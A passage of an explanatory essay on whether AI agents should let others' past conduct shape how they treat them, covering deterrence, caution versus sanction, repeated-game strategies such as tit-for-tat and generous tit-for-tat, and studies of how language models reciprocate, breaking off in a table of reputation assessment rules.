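# Should AI agents condition their treatment of others on past conduct?

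## What it means to treat others according to their past conduct

People often let someone's past conduct affect how they treat that person now. A lender checks old debts before making a new loan, and a landlord calls a prospective tenant's previous landlord. AI agents have begun to face the same choice. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reserves the word "agent" for an AI model that decides how to carry out a task and which tools to use, rather than following a fixed script. It plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a human's input. Besides the model, an agent has a "harness" (the instructions and guardrails it works under), tools such as email or payment software, and an environment that determines which files and systems it can reach. Many agents can also consult a stored record of what the people and agents they deal with have done. Whether that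 record should change how an agent treats them is a question of both strategy and ethics.

Suppose a small pump-repair firm leaves its purchasing to an AI agent. Last month a seller's agent sold it two hundred rubber seals advertised as pressure-tested, and forty of them leaked. The same seller's agent now offers another batch at a good price. Apart from any refund for the forty, the purchasing agent can deal as before, ask for a deposit that the seller forfeits if the goods fail again, refuse this offer but consider the next, or refuse this seller for good. Whatever it decides, it can also warn other buyers.

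The case is plausible. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office marketplace, agents acting for 69 employees made 186 deals for real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to the employees for approval.

Conditioning means treating someone differently depending on what that person or agent did before. The purchasing agent conditions if it would have answered the same offer differently had the forty seals held. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses a model in which each player sees every other player as good or bad. It represents a strategy as a pair of numbers, the probability of helping someone good and the probability of helping someone bad. A player with the strategy (1, 0) conditions,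 because it helps only those it sees as good. A player that ignores past conduct could follow (1, 1) and help everyone, or (0, 0) and help no one.

### Four reasons for letting the past count

The forty seals might matter for four quite different reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One purpose is to give incentives. If the seller loses future orders by shipping bad seals, whoever runs the seller's agent has a reason to ship good ones. This only works if the seller learns of the buyer's policy and can respond to it. Refusing once, with an explanation, may be enough. Warning other buyers harms the seller more. Refusing permanently is the strongest threat in advance, but it is an awkward incentive because once the buyer carries it out, the seller has nothing left to gain from this buyer by improving.

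Past conduct is also evidence that an agent may use to predict future conduct. If forty of two hundred items from a seller leaked, the agent has reason to raise its estimate of leaks in the next batch. A deposit that matches the risk protects the buyer even if the seller learns nothing from it. If the seller has since changed factories, the evidence is weaker, and at some point the prediction no longer gives the agent a reason to deal with the seller differently than it did before the leaks.

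Past conduct can also matter because of desert, the moral relation in which someone merits good or bad treatment because of what they did or are. What the seller deserves depends heavily on whether its side knew last month that nobody had tested the seals, or whether its own supplier had deceived it. That difference may matter little for prediction, since a deceived seller who keeps the same supplier can be as bad a risk as a liar. A liar might deserve to lose an order, but a permanent ban over forty seals seems disproportionate, even to someone who is confident (as many philosophers are not) that wrongdoers deserve worse treatment and that a purchasing agent is the right party to impose it.

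The last reason is to express disapproval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* traces wide acceptance of this idea to a 1965 article by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that punishment differs from "nonpunitive penalties" such as parking tickets and demotions because it condemns the offender. Adding a deposit clause doesn't condemn the seller. The purchasing agent can do that by telling the seller that advertising untested seals as tested was dishonest, even while accepting the new offer on the old terms.

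The reasons for requiring a deposit don't always apply together. Suppose the seller's owner will close the business after this sale. The buyer can no longer improve the seller's later behaviour, although other sellers may be watching, but the risk of bad seals is as high as before and perhaps higher. Or suppose an independent inspector has checked every seal in the new batch. The buyer then doesn't need the deposit for protection, but the seller still deserves whatever it deserved for last month's conduct.

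Different decisions about how to respond to past conduct can rest on different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separates why a society should punish at all from whom it may punish and how much, and allows that the answers may depend on different values. A marketplace could penalise bad sellers to deter them but limit each penalty to what the seller deserves.

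### Caution and sanction

The buyer may treat the seller worse as caution or as a sanction. Caution means imposing worse terms only to reduce expected future harm. A sanction means imposing them because of what the seller did, to deter such conduct or to give what the seller deserves. The two often look the same from the outside, but worse treatment is caution if the buyer would stop it on learning that the seller would be harmless from now on, and a sanction if not.

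Under this test, the deposit is caution because the agent would stop requiring it. A single refusal meant to punish the seller for last month's conduct is a sanction because it would go ahead regardless. A permanent refusal could be either, so the agent, or whoever wrote its instructions, has to be asked what the refusal is for. Where the motives are mixed, the test separates the part of the treatment that would end from the part that would remain.

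US federal purchasing rules distinguish protection from punishment. Under *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies may "debar" a contractor (shut it out of government contracts for a time) only for the government's protection and "not for purposes of punishment". A firm with a fraud conviction may therefore try to show its "present responsibility", though it bears the burden of proof. Officials should consider whether it has paid restitution, disciplined the staff involved or brought in new controls. They also weigh how serious the misconduct was, which is evidence of risk as well as a measure of guilt. A debarred firm loses the same contracts whatever the motive, but the motive changes which arguments can get it reinstated.

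Caution toward someone does not require that they be at fault. Thomas Douglas's *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* compares quarantine with the detention of offenders who have already served as much time as they could deserve. Both confine people who do not deserve it, in order to prevent harm. The Stanford entry also cites philosophers who deny that incapacitation, making an offender unable to offend again, is a genuinely punitive aim.

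Deterrence makes the test slightly harder to apply. A buyer who refuses purely to reform this seller has no reason to continue once the seller has reformed. But if refusals always end on reform, a seller can plan to ship bad seals, keep the money and then reform. To deter this, a buyer has to keep refusing even after the seller has become harmless, which is why refusing in order to deter counts as a sanction.

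### Group, role and guesswork

Some practices resemble conditioning on conduct but depend on something else, such as group membership. The purchasing agent might refuse every seller from a certain country, or every agent that runs on a certain company's model. The individual seller did nothing to cause the refusal and has no way to end it.

Treating others according to their role differs from treating them according to their past conduct. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to give most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" (the businesses that build products on Claude), then to users. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. If a seller's agent sends instructions, Claude should treat them as information and need not obey. This doesn't imply that the agent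 has behaved badly, only that it isn't one of the parties Claude works for. The constitution also makes treatment depend on conduct. Claude should be courteous to other parties' agents "if they maintain basic courtesy also", and may treat them with suspicion once they are clearly adversarial. An operator can also lose some trust by asking for clearly harmful behaviour.

Finally, an agent can predict without any record. Suppose a seller with no history offers seals at half the usual price, and the purchasing agent asks for a deposit. The agent might set the same terms for the same purpose with the seller of the leaking seals, but the new seller has no past conduct for it to consider.

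### Two games

Much of the theory of conditioning uses two small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, which means to bear a cost that benefits the other player, or to defect, which means to refuse. Sound seals and prompt full payment would be cooperation by seller and buyer. These are the customary payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

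| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives the general conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0 in this example. The second inequality ensures that two players score more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 each per round.

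In the donation game, one player, the donor, decides whether to pay a cost c to give a passive recipient a larger benefit b. If two players act as donors to each other at the same time, the result is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) has language-model agents play with b = 5 and c = 1, values that would give payoffs of 5, 4, 0 and −1 in simultaneous play. Cooperating in the donation game always costs the donor c, whereas with the payoffs in the table it costs 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperation is worth protecting only if it produces a joint gain. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that this gain shrinks as c approaches b, and that at b = c cooperation only moves value from one player to the other.

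Strangers who play either game only once have no past conduct to condition on. If the game is repeated, a player can practise direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated it. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is the famous example. The one-sided donation game suits indirect reciprocity, where a donor looks at how the recipient treated third parties. Both kinds of reciprocity require a player to be able to single someone out, which is not always possible. In the three-player version in *Coopshift* (2026), a cooperator pays c once and gives b to each of the other two players, so it cannot withhold help from a defector without also withholding it from a bystander.

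Both games are about incentives. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't distinguish a seller who lied from one whose supplier deceived it, and retaliating in the model does not by itself condemn anyone. Results from the games bear on what someone deserves only with further argument.

### What is different about AI agents

Shopkeepers have always had to decide how to deal with bad suppliers, but their memories fade, which may partly explain much human forgiveness. A database entry about forty faulty seals doesn't fade, so it could still affect how an agent treats the supplier ten years later unless someone sets a date after which it no longer counts. An agent may also have no memory of the supplier because nobody connected it to a record. Designers therefore have to choose how long past conduct affects an agent's treatment of others, whereas people mostly don't choose how long they hold a grudge.

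The number of people an agent deals with also matters. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude is "in an unusually repeated game" because it deals with so many people. Their concern is honesty, since a lie that is excusable in one case could damage trust everywhere, but the point also applies to how an agent responds to past conduct. A shopkeeper who bans people too quickly wrongs a few customers, while a widely used agent with the same fault repeats it across a vast number of dealings. Impartialists, who hold that everyone's interests count equally, will want to weigh every one of those refusals.

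Agents can also share records of past conduct. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, as a standard for checking whether an agent is who it claims to be and whether it has "behaved well". With shared records, a warning from one pump-repair firm can reach buyers who never saw the seals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a stronger arrangement, in which agents must refuse service to a sanctioned agent or risk sanctions themselves. A buyer who thought a sanctioned seller had reformed would then risk sanctions by trading with it.

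Copying makes it harder to treat AI agents according to their past conduct. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can copy, split, merge and vanish, which raises the legal question "Which AI Did It?" They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They argue that a sanction on the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm. Even when a sanction reaches the right AI, its effect may not last. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) compares the value of keeping a good reputation with what an agent can gain by cheating now, and observes that the loss of reputation need not be permanent where a new identity is easy to get.

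Human institutions face a version of this problem. Federal debarment rules count it as a sign of common control when a business formed after a debarment has the same or similar management or owners as the debarred one. Officials may extend the exclusion to affiliates if they name them and let them respond. There are more options for software. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates a market with sixteen route-planning providers and sixteen exact copies of their planners, and describes several ways to classify a copy: as a new supplier with its own duties, as a skill that the original owner licenses out, or as another member of a lineage that shares a single duty. The simulation shows that a market can run with these classifications but does not test their drawbacks.

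Suppose the seller's owner shuts down the agent that sold the leaking seals and starts an exact copy under a new name. The old record is still just as good as evidence about the copy, which runs on the same model and instructions and perhaps buys from the same factory. Refusing to deal with the copy works as an incentive only if the loss affects the owner, who decides what the copies sell. It is much less clear whether the copy deserves worse treatment because of last month's seals, or whom a rebuke would address.

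## Repaying a partner's own past actions

A seller that cares only about money may still ship good seals if it expects the buyer to order again. Game theorists model this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the same two players meet again with a fixed probability δ, so a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and ten if δ is 0.9.

It matters that neither player knows which round is the last. If both know that the match ends after round ten, a self-interested player defects in that round because the other has no later round in which to respond. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every earlier round.

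### How likely the next round has to be

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that defects against a cooperator immediately gets 5 instead of 3. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on what the partner does afterwards.

The harshest response is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the match. A player that always cooperates with it expects a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets 5 now and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

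Because tit-for-tat only copies the last move (it opens by cooperating), a defector has a cheaper way out. The defector can cooperate while tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two are back on good terms in the third round. Those two rounds pay 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so the trick is profitable unless 3 + 3δ ≥ 5. To deter it, δ must be at least 2/3. (Defecting for good earns the same against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so a δ of 1/2 is enough to deter that.)

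Tit-for-tat needs a longer expected relationship than grim trigger, an average of three rounds instead of two, because it resumes cooperating after a defector cooperates again. For other payoffs, the thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P) for grim trigger and (T − R)/(R − S) for tit-for-tat.

When δ is above a strategy's threshold, two players using that strategy can sustain cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. Cooperation isn't guaranteed to start, though, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ.

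People cooperate more with partners they will meet again. In a hundred-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), subjects cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners kept changing (cited in Gao and Raffo, 2026, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*). Changing partners removes the partner's history as well as the shared future, so the gap can't all be attributed to the prospect of meeting again.

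### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds apply to a player facing one known strategy. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which strategies do well against an unknown mixture of others. Game theorists submitted fourteen programs to the tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The programs played each other and a random player in matches of 200 rounds, with the payoffs used here. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest program and won. It also won a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from people who could study the results of the first.

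Tit-for-tat came first on total points because so many of its matches settled into mutual cooperation. It could not outscore its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than its partner does.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from this: don't envy the partner's score, don't be the first to defect, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The last applies directly to the purchasing agent. A partner that can't work out how its conduct affects the agent's response has no reason to behave better, so an elaborate secret scoring formula would weaken much of the incentive it was meant to create.

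How much forgiveness worked best depended on which other programs were entered. In the first tournament, the lowest-scoring program among those that never defected first was a version of grim trigger. Axelrod calculated that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won that tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. Tit-for-tat's two wins are good evidence that simple reciprocity is robust, but they don't show that it is the best strategy everywhere. Both tournaments were also almost free of errors, which are common in real dealings.

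### What one mistake does

Even if we ignore errors, tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate has a flaw, because a wronged player can do better by not carrying it out. Suppose δ is above 2/3 and a partner who also plays tit-for-tat has just defected. Retaliating earns the player 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth less at this δ than the 3 every round it would get by letting the defection pass.

Now suppose the defection was a mistake. The seller sent sound seals, but the carrier crushed them. The two players' moves in this round determine their moves in the next, and there are only four cases.

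| This round | Next round if nobody slips | Next round if one player slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both cooperate | One defects, the other cooperates |
| First defects, second cooperates | First cooperates, second defects | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| First cooperates, second defects | First defects, second cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Both defect | Both defect | One defects, the other cooperates |

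A single slip moves the pair from the first row to one of the middle two. They then alternate between those two rows, each player punishing the other's last defection, until another slip occurs. If the player about to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until another slip. These two accidents are equally likely, and over a long match the pair spends a quarter of its time in each row. The average payoff therefore falls from 3 a round to (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

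Making errors rarer delays the decline but doesn't change that long-run average. If each player makes an error once in a thousand moves, the first error comes after about 500 rounds, so a pair that meets thirty times will probably never notice the problem. Agents that trade with each other hundreds of times a day would reach that first error within days.

### How much forgiveness a strategy can afford

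In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a remedy called generous tit-for-tat. A player using it always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. The right q is the largest one that doesn't make defecting profitable.

In a match that is very unlikely to end soon, a partner who defects once gains 2 in that round. If it cooperates in the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the partner gets 0 instead of 3. A single defection has no expected gain if 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects in every round gets 5 when forgiven and 1 when not, an average of 1 + 4q. That is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating as long as q is at most 1/2. The first limit is lower, so the forgiveness rate for these payoffs is 1/3.

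At that rate, a slip between two generous players leads to an average of two retaliations before one of them forgives. If errors are rare, both players average almost 3 points a round. Programmers sometimes choose a lower rate. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) give their version a 10% chance of forgiving, which implies an average of nine retaliations per slip.

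The shorter the expected interaction, the less generous an agent can be. With δ included, the condition becomes 2 ≤ 3δ(1 − q), so the maximum q is about 0.26 when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is 2/3, the threshold for plain tit-for-tat. A buyer can therefore overlook more from a supplier it expects to use for years than from one it may use only twice.

Win-stay, lose-shift can end a feud without randomness. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Suppose two players use this strategy and one defects by mistake. That player gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake.

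Win-stay, lose-shift has drawbacks, though. If it defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, it gets 5 and keeps defecting. Against someone who always defects, it returns to cooperation every second round, so the defector gets 5, 1, 5, 1, an average of 3. With these payoffs, the defector would have earned the same average by cooperating. Because the 5 comes first, defecting scores slightly higher in any match that might end, so the strategy doesn't quite deter constant defection.

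People under noise behave roughly as these calculations suggest they should. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). The probability of another round was 7/8, so the average match lasted eight rounds. In the main treatments the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8, or about two moves per match. Subjects learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw their partner's resulting move without learning whether it had been reversed. Cooperation gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times what the cooperator gave up.

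Subjects cooperated substantially more in the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The successful strategies in those treatments were "lenient" (they didn't retaliate for a first defection), and many were also "forgiving" (they tried to return to cooperation after punishing). Cooperative strategies earned more there than uncooperative ones, although subjects played very differently from one another.

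Leniency makes sense at that error rate. A partner who always means to cooperate will appear to defect in one round out of eight, but twice in a row only once in 64. Waiting for a second defection before retaliating has little downside and avoids most punishment of partners who meant to cooperate. Setting an expiry date on records is a similar way to forgive, but it depends on time instead of on what the partner does next.

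### Building the response into a learning agent

Tit-for-tat requires each move to be labelled as cooperation or defection. A purchasing agent sees prices, delivery dates and leaking seals, so it has to decide what counts as cooperation before it can reciprocate.

In their 2020 working draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché propose a way to do this for agents that learn by trial and error. The people deploying the agents first agree on a "welfare function", a formula for how good an outcome is for both sides together. In the experiments, it is the sum of the two players' rewards. Each agent then learns a cooperative policy that maximises this function. Each agent also learns a punishment policy, trained on the negative of the other player's reward, to make the other player worse off.

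In Clifton and Riché's "learning tit-for-tat", the agent uses a statistical test to decide whether its partner has deviated from a cooperative learning rule. It starts from the hypothesis that the partner is following the rule, then compares how well two models explain the partner's recent moves. One model is built on that hypothesis, and the other fits the moves as closely as possible. If the second explains them much better, the agent concludes that the partner has deviated. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, it then punishes for one episode before going back to cooperating.

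Two such agents reached the best joint payoff. When one was paired with a naive learner that pursued only its own reward, the agent detected the deviation and both ended up defecting. The test could distinguish these two kinds of partner, though a naive learner does not try to hide its behavior.

The draft also contains a proof for the easier case in which each agent can verify the other's learning rule. Under some technical conditions, two agents that punish for a limited time will learn to cooperate, and neither owner can gain by deploying a different agent. Clifton and Riché note that grim trigger would also have given an equilibrium, but they chose limited punishment because they wanted penalties no more severe than deterrence requires. In their construction, a punishment must still last long enough for the agent to learn how to punish and for the loss to take effect.

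The weak point is the welfare function, which defines a fair deal. If one firm thinks a fair deal splits the profit equally and another thinks it maximises total profit, each firm's agent may classify the other's honest conduct as a deviation and start punishing it. Better statistics won't help, because neither agent has made an error. Their owners have to agree beforehand on what counts as fair, which is easier for two firms signing a supply contract than for strangers.

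*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reasons about its partner's motives. This "Bayesian Reciprocator" multiplies its partner's payoff by the probability it assigns to the partner valuing others in the same way, then adds the result to its own payoff. If helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, the agent helps whenever that probability is above 1/3. The probability starts at 1/2, so the agent helps on its first move.

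The advantage shows when a partner refuses to help. Suppose that one move in ten goes wrong, and that Bob, a Reciprocator, thinks Alice has a 50% chance of being a Reciprocator, a 25% chance of being selfish and a 25% chance of being an unconditional altruist. If Alice's refusal is unprovoked, the probability that she is a Reciprocator drops to about 17%, and Bob stops helping. But if Bob has just refused to help her, a Reciprocator would refuse in return, so the probability rises to about 64%. Bob then has good reason to help next time, whereas a tit-for-tat player would consider only her refusal and refuse in return.

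In evolutionary simulations, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation across a wider range of games and error rates. To do this, each agent must estimate what its partner believes about it, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say is essential for telling a justified refusal from a selfish one. They also call the agent "parochial" because it gives weight only to partners of its own type. It would give no weight to an altruist, even one it had correctly identified. A designer who objected to this would have to change the agent's formula.

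The Bayesian Reciprocator infers whether Alice is selfish in order to predict how she will act and to decide how much her payoff should count. No step in the calculation depends on what she deserves.

### How language models respond to a partner's defection

Language models have some tendency to reciprocate, though nobody programmed it as a rule. Experiments on earlier models are now mostly of historical interest. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that models of the GPT-4 period did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, and poorly at coordination. Payne and Alloui-Cros entered small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku in evolutionary tournaments and found that even these had distinct styles. Gemini models exploited cooperators, while Claude was quick to restore cooperation.

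*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest recent comparison, covering 25 models. It measures how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated, and how often it did so right after its partner defected, across ten games that include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
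|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first four models clearly condition on what the partner did. GPT-5 Mini mostly defects whatever the partner did, and Llama cooperates slightly more with partners who have just defected, which no known strategy prescribes. The reciprocating models all forgive far less often than the 1/3 of the time that generous tit-for-tat allows.

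Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim trigger, but the figures don't quite establish this. A strict tit-for-tat player would also cooperate 0% of the time after a defection. Grim trigger differs because it keeps defecting after the partner has returned to cooperation. Gemini's lower rates in the first column are consistent with such a grudge, but also with other explanations. The larger models played only one trial in each condition, so differences of two or three percentage points between them mean little.

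In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model fifty times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. When the model had cooperated and its partner had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time, and only Llama 3.3 70B sometimes cooperated (13 times out of 50). The models differed more in whether they would cooperate after both players had defected. Claude always did, Llama did 28 times, Gemini 21 times and GPT-4o never.

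Pal and colleagues identify GPT-4o's answers as grim trigger and Claude's as a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only when its partner has just exploited it. Forgiver came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments they ran among the five models' strategies when each strategy also played a copy of itself. Forgiver is still vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two Forgivers defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players do. They recover more easily than tit-for-tat players once both defect in the same round, so with rare errors they average 2.75 a round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat and 3 for full cooperation.

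The same Llama model looks like generous tit-for-tat in Pal and colleagues' experiment and like the reverse of a reciprocator in Affonso's. Pal and colleagues showed the model one previous round and didn't state the match's length, while Affonso gave it the whole history, usually of a ten-round match, and pooled several games. How a model reciprocates seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the situation. Even one extra round of history can matter. When Pal and colleagues showed the models two past rounds instead of one, Claude defected against a partner who had exploited it two rounds earlier, even though both had cooperated since.

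### Whether they respond to the future, and how fast to a change

If models cooperated for the reasons in the threshold calculations, they would cooperate less as the match became more likely to end, and some do. When Pal and colleagues raised the chance of stopping after each round from 1% to 50%, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less willing to resume cooperation after mutual defection. Claude played Forgiver throughout, although at a 50% chance of stopping, a partner gets the equivalent of 3.67 a round by always defecting against Forgiver and only 3 by cooperating. Llama switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. Grim trigger is the only strategy described here that can still sustain cooperation at 50%.

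The models differ more in games with a known final round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, while human players typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not be looking ahead. Affonso acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

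There is less evidence on how quickly models notice that a partner has changed. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had a partner switch strategy in the middle of a match. In their results table, the best model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but only ten people took part, and they contradict the table in their introduction, where they write that the model adapted more slowly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which neither people nor language models easily restored trust after a partner defected.

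Small open models sometimes fail to respond to how a partner has treated them. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them against programmed partners, some generous and some extortionate. It compared how often the models cooperated after being exploited with how often they did so after mutual cooperation. On average, models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated 49 percentage points less often after being exploited. Ordinary instruction-following models cooperated 7 points more often, so partners could exploit them without penalty. However, the reasoning models often defected because they worked out the best move for a single round. A one-sentence reminder that the best move now may not give the best total made one of them, Qwen3-8B, distinguish much better between generous and extortionate partners, but it did not help the instruction-following model that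 received it.

Newer commercial models can be just as unresponsive in a group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a game where six players must together pay enough into a pool to avert a disaster. When the other five players were scripts that never paid, the target was out of reach, so the best response was to pay nothing, but no model did. Players in this game can't respond to one player individually, so it isn't a clean test of direct reciprocity. Still, the result suggests that some of what looks like conditional cooperation between copies of a model is a fixed habit of paying a fair share.

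Errors hurt strategies written by models as well as those written by people. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. The strategies then competed in simulated populations where high scorers gradually replaced low scorers. When populations started with equal numbers of each type, making 10% of moves go wrong raised the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt, the share rose from 2% to 24%, not far below the 33% expected by chance.

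Whoever deploys an agent can override these tendencies, perhaps without meaning to. When Pal and colleagues added the single sentence "Be a saint" to their neutral prompt, four of the five models cooperated unconditionally. A sentence telling them to exploit the other agent made all five defect. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost every time, although that is a poor way to maximise points with a partner who reciprocates. A pump-repair firm could easily write something similar in its purchasing agent's instructions. Changing the model can have as large an effect as changing the prompt. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. A supplier that had learned how the firm's agent repays good and bad deliveries would have to learn it again after an upgrade.

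## Judging others by how they treated third parties

The pump-repair firm's purchasing agent will often meet sellers it has never bought from. With them it can only practise indirect reciprocity, by responding to how they treated other buyers. Indirect reciprocity gives agents a reason to behave well even when the same two may never meet again. The hard part is that it requires them to judge dealings they took no part in.

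### When helping a stranger pays

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, found that indirect reciprocity can last only if the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit (c/b).

A simple version of the argument uses the donation game, with each agent acting as donor and recipient equally often. Donors refuse anyone they know to be bad and help everyone else. They treat a recipient they know nothing about as good, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also assumes. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. An agent that always helps has a good reputation, so over one turn in each role it gives up c and receives b, a total of b − c. An agent that never helps gives up nothing, but it receives b only from donors who don't know its reputation, an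 average of (1 − q)b. Helping earns more if b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

Suppose help gives the recipient a benefit of b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the helper. Helping then earns more than never helping only if donors know more than 20% of reputations. A helper earns 4, while an agent that never helps earns 2.5 if donors know half of all reputations and 4.5 if they know one in ten.

The same ratio appears in direct reciprocity. With these values of b and c, grim trigger and tit-for-tat both need at least a 0.2 chance of another round. The chance that an agent's past conduct is known therefore plays the same role as the chance of meeting again. Future payoffs still matter, though. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues prove that when everyone sees every action, self-interested agents can sustain cooperation if they value a payoff in the next round at least c/b times as much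 as one now. If only the donor and recipient see the action, or if everyone knows which round is the last, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to cooperate.

### How to judge a refusal

The calculation assumes that anyone who refuses to help is selfish. Suppose the seller of the leaking seals, now known across the market as a cheat, asks a gasket maker's agent to give up a delivery slot. The gasket maker would lose 1 and the seller would gain 5. The agent refuses, as a donor should under indirect reciprocity, but an onlooker who sees only the refusal can't tell it from selfishness.

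Observers therefore need an assessment rule, which determines whether an action makes the actor's reputation good or bad. Theorists have studied four simple rules at length. Each column shows the reputation a donor gets for the action.

| Assessment rule | Helps someone good | Refuses someone good | Helps someone bad | Refuses someone bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
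| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

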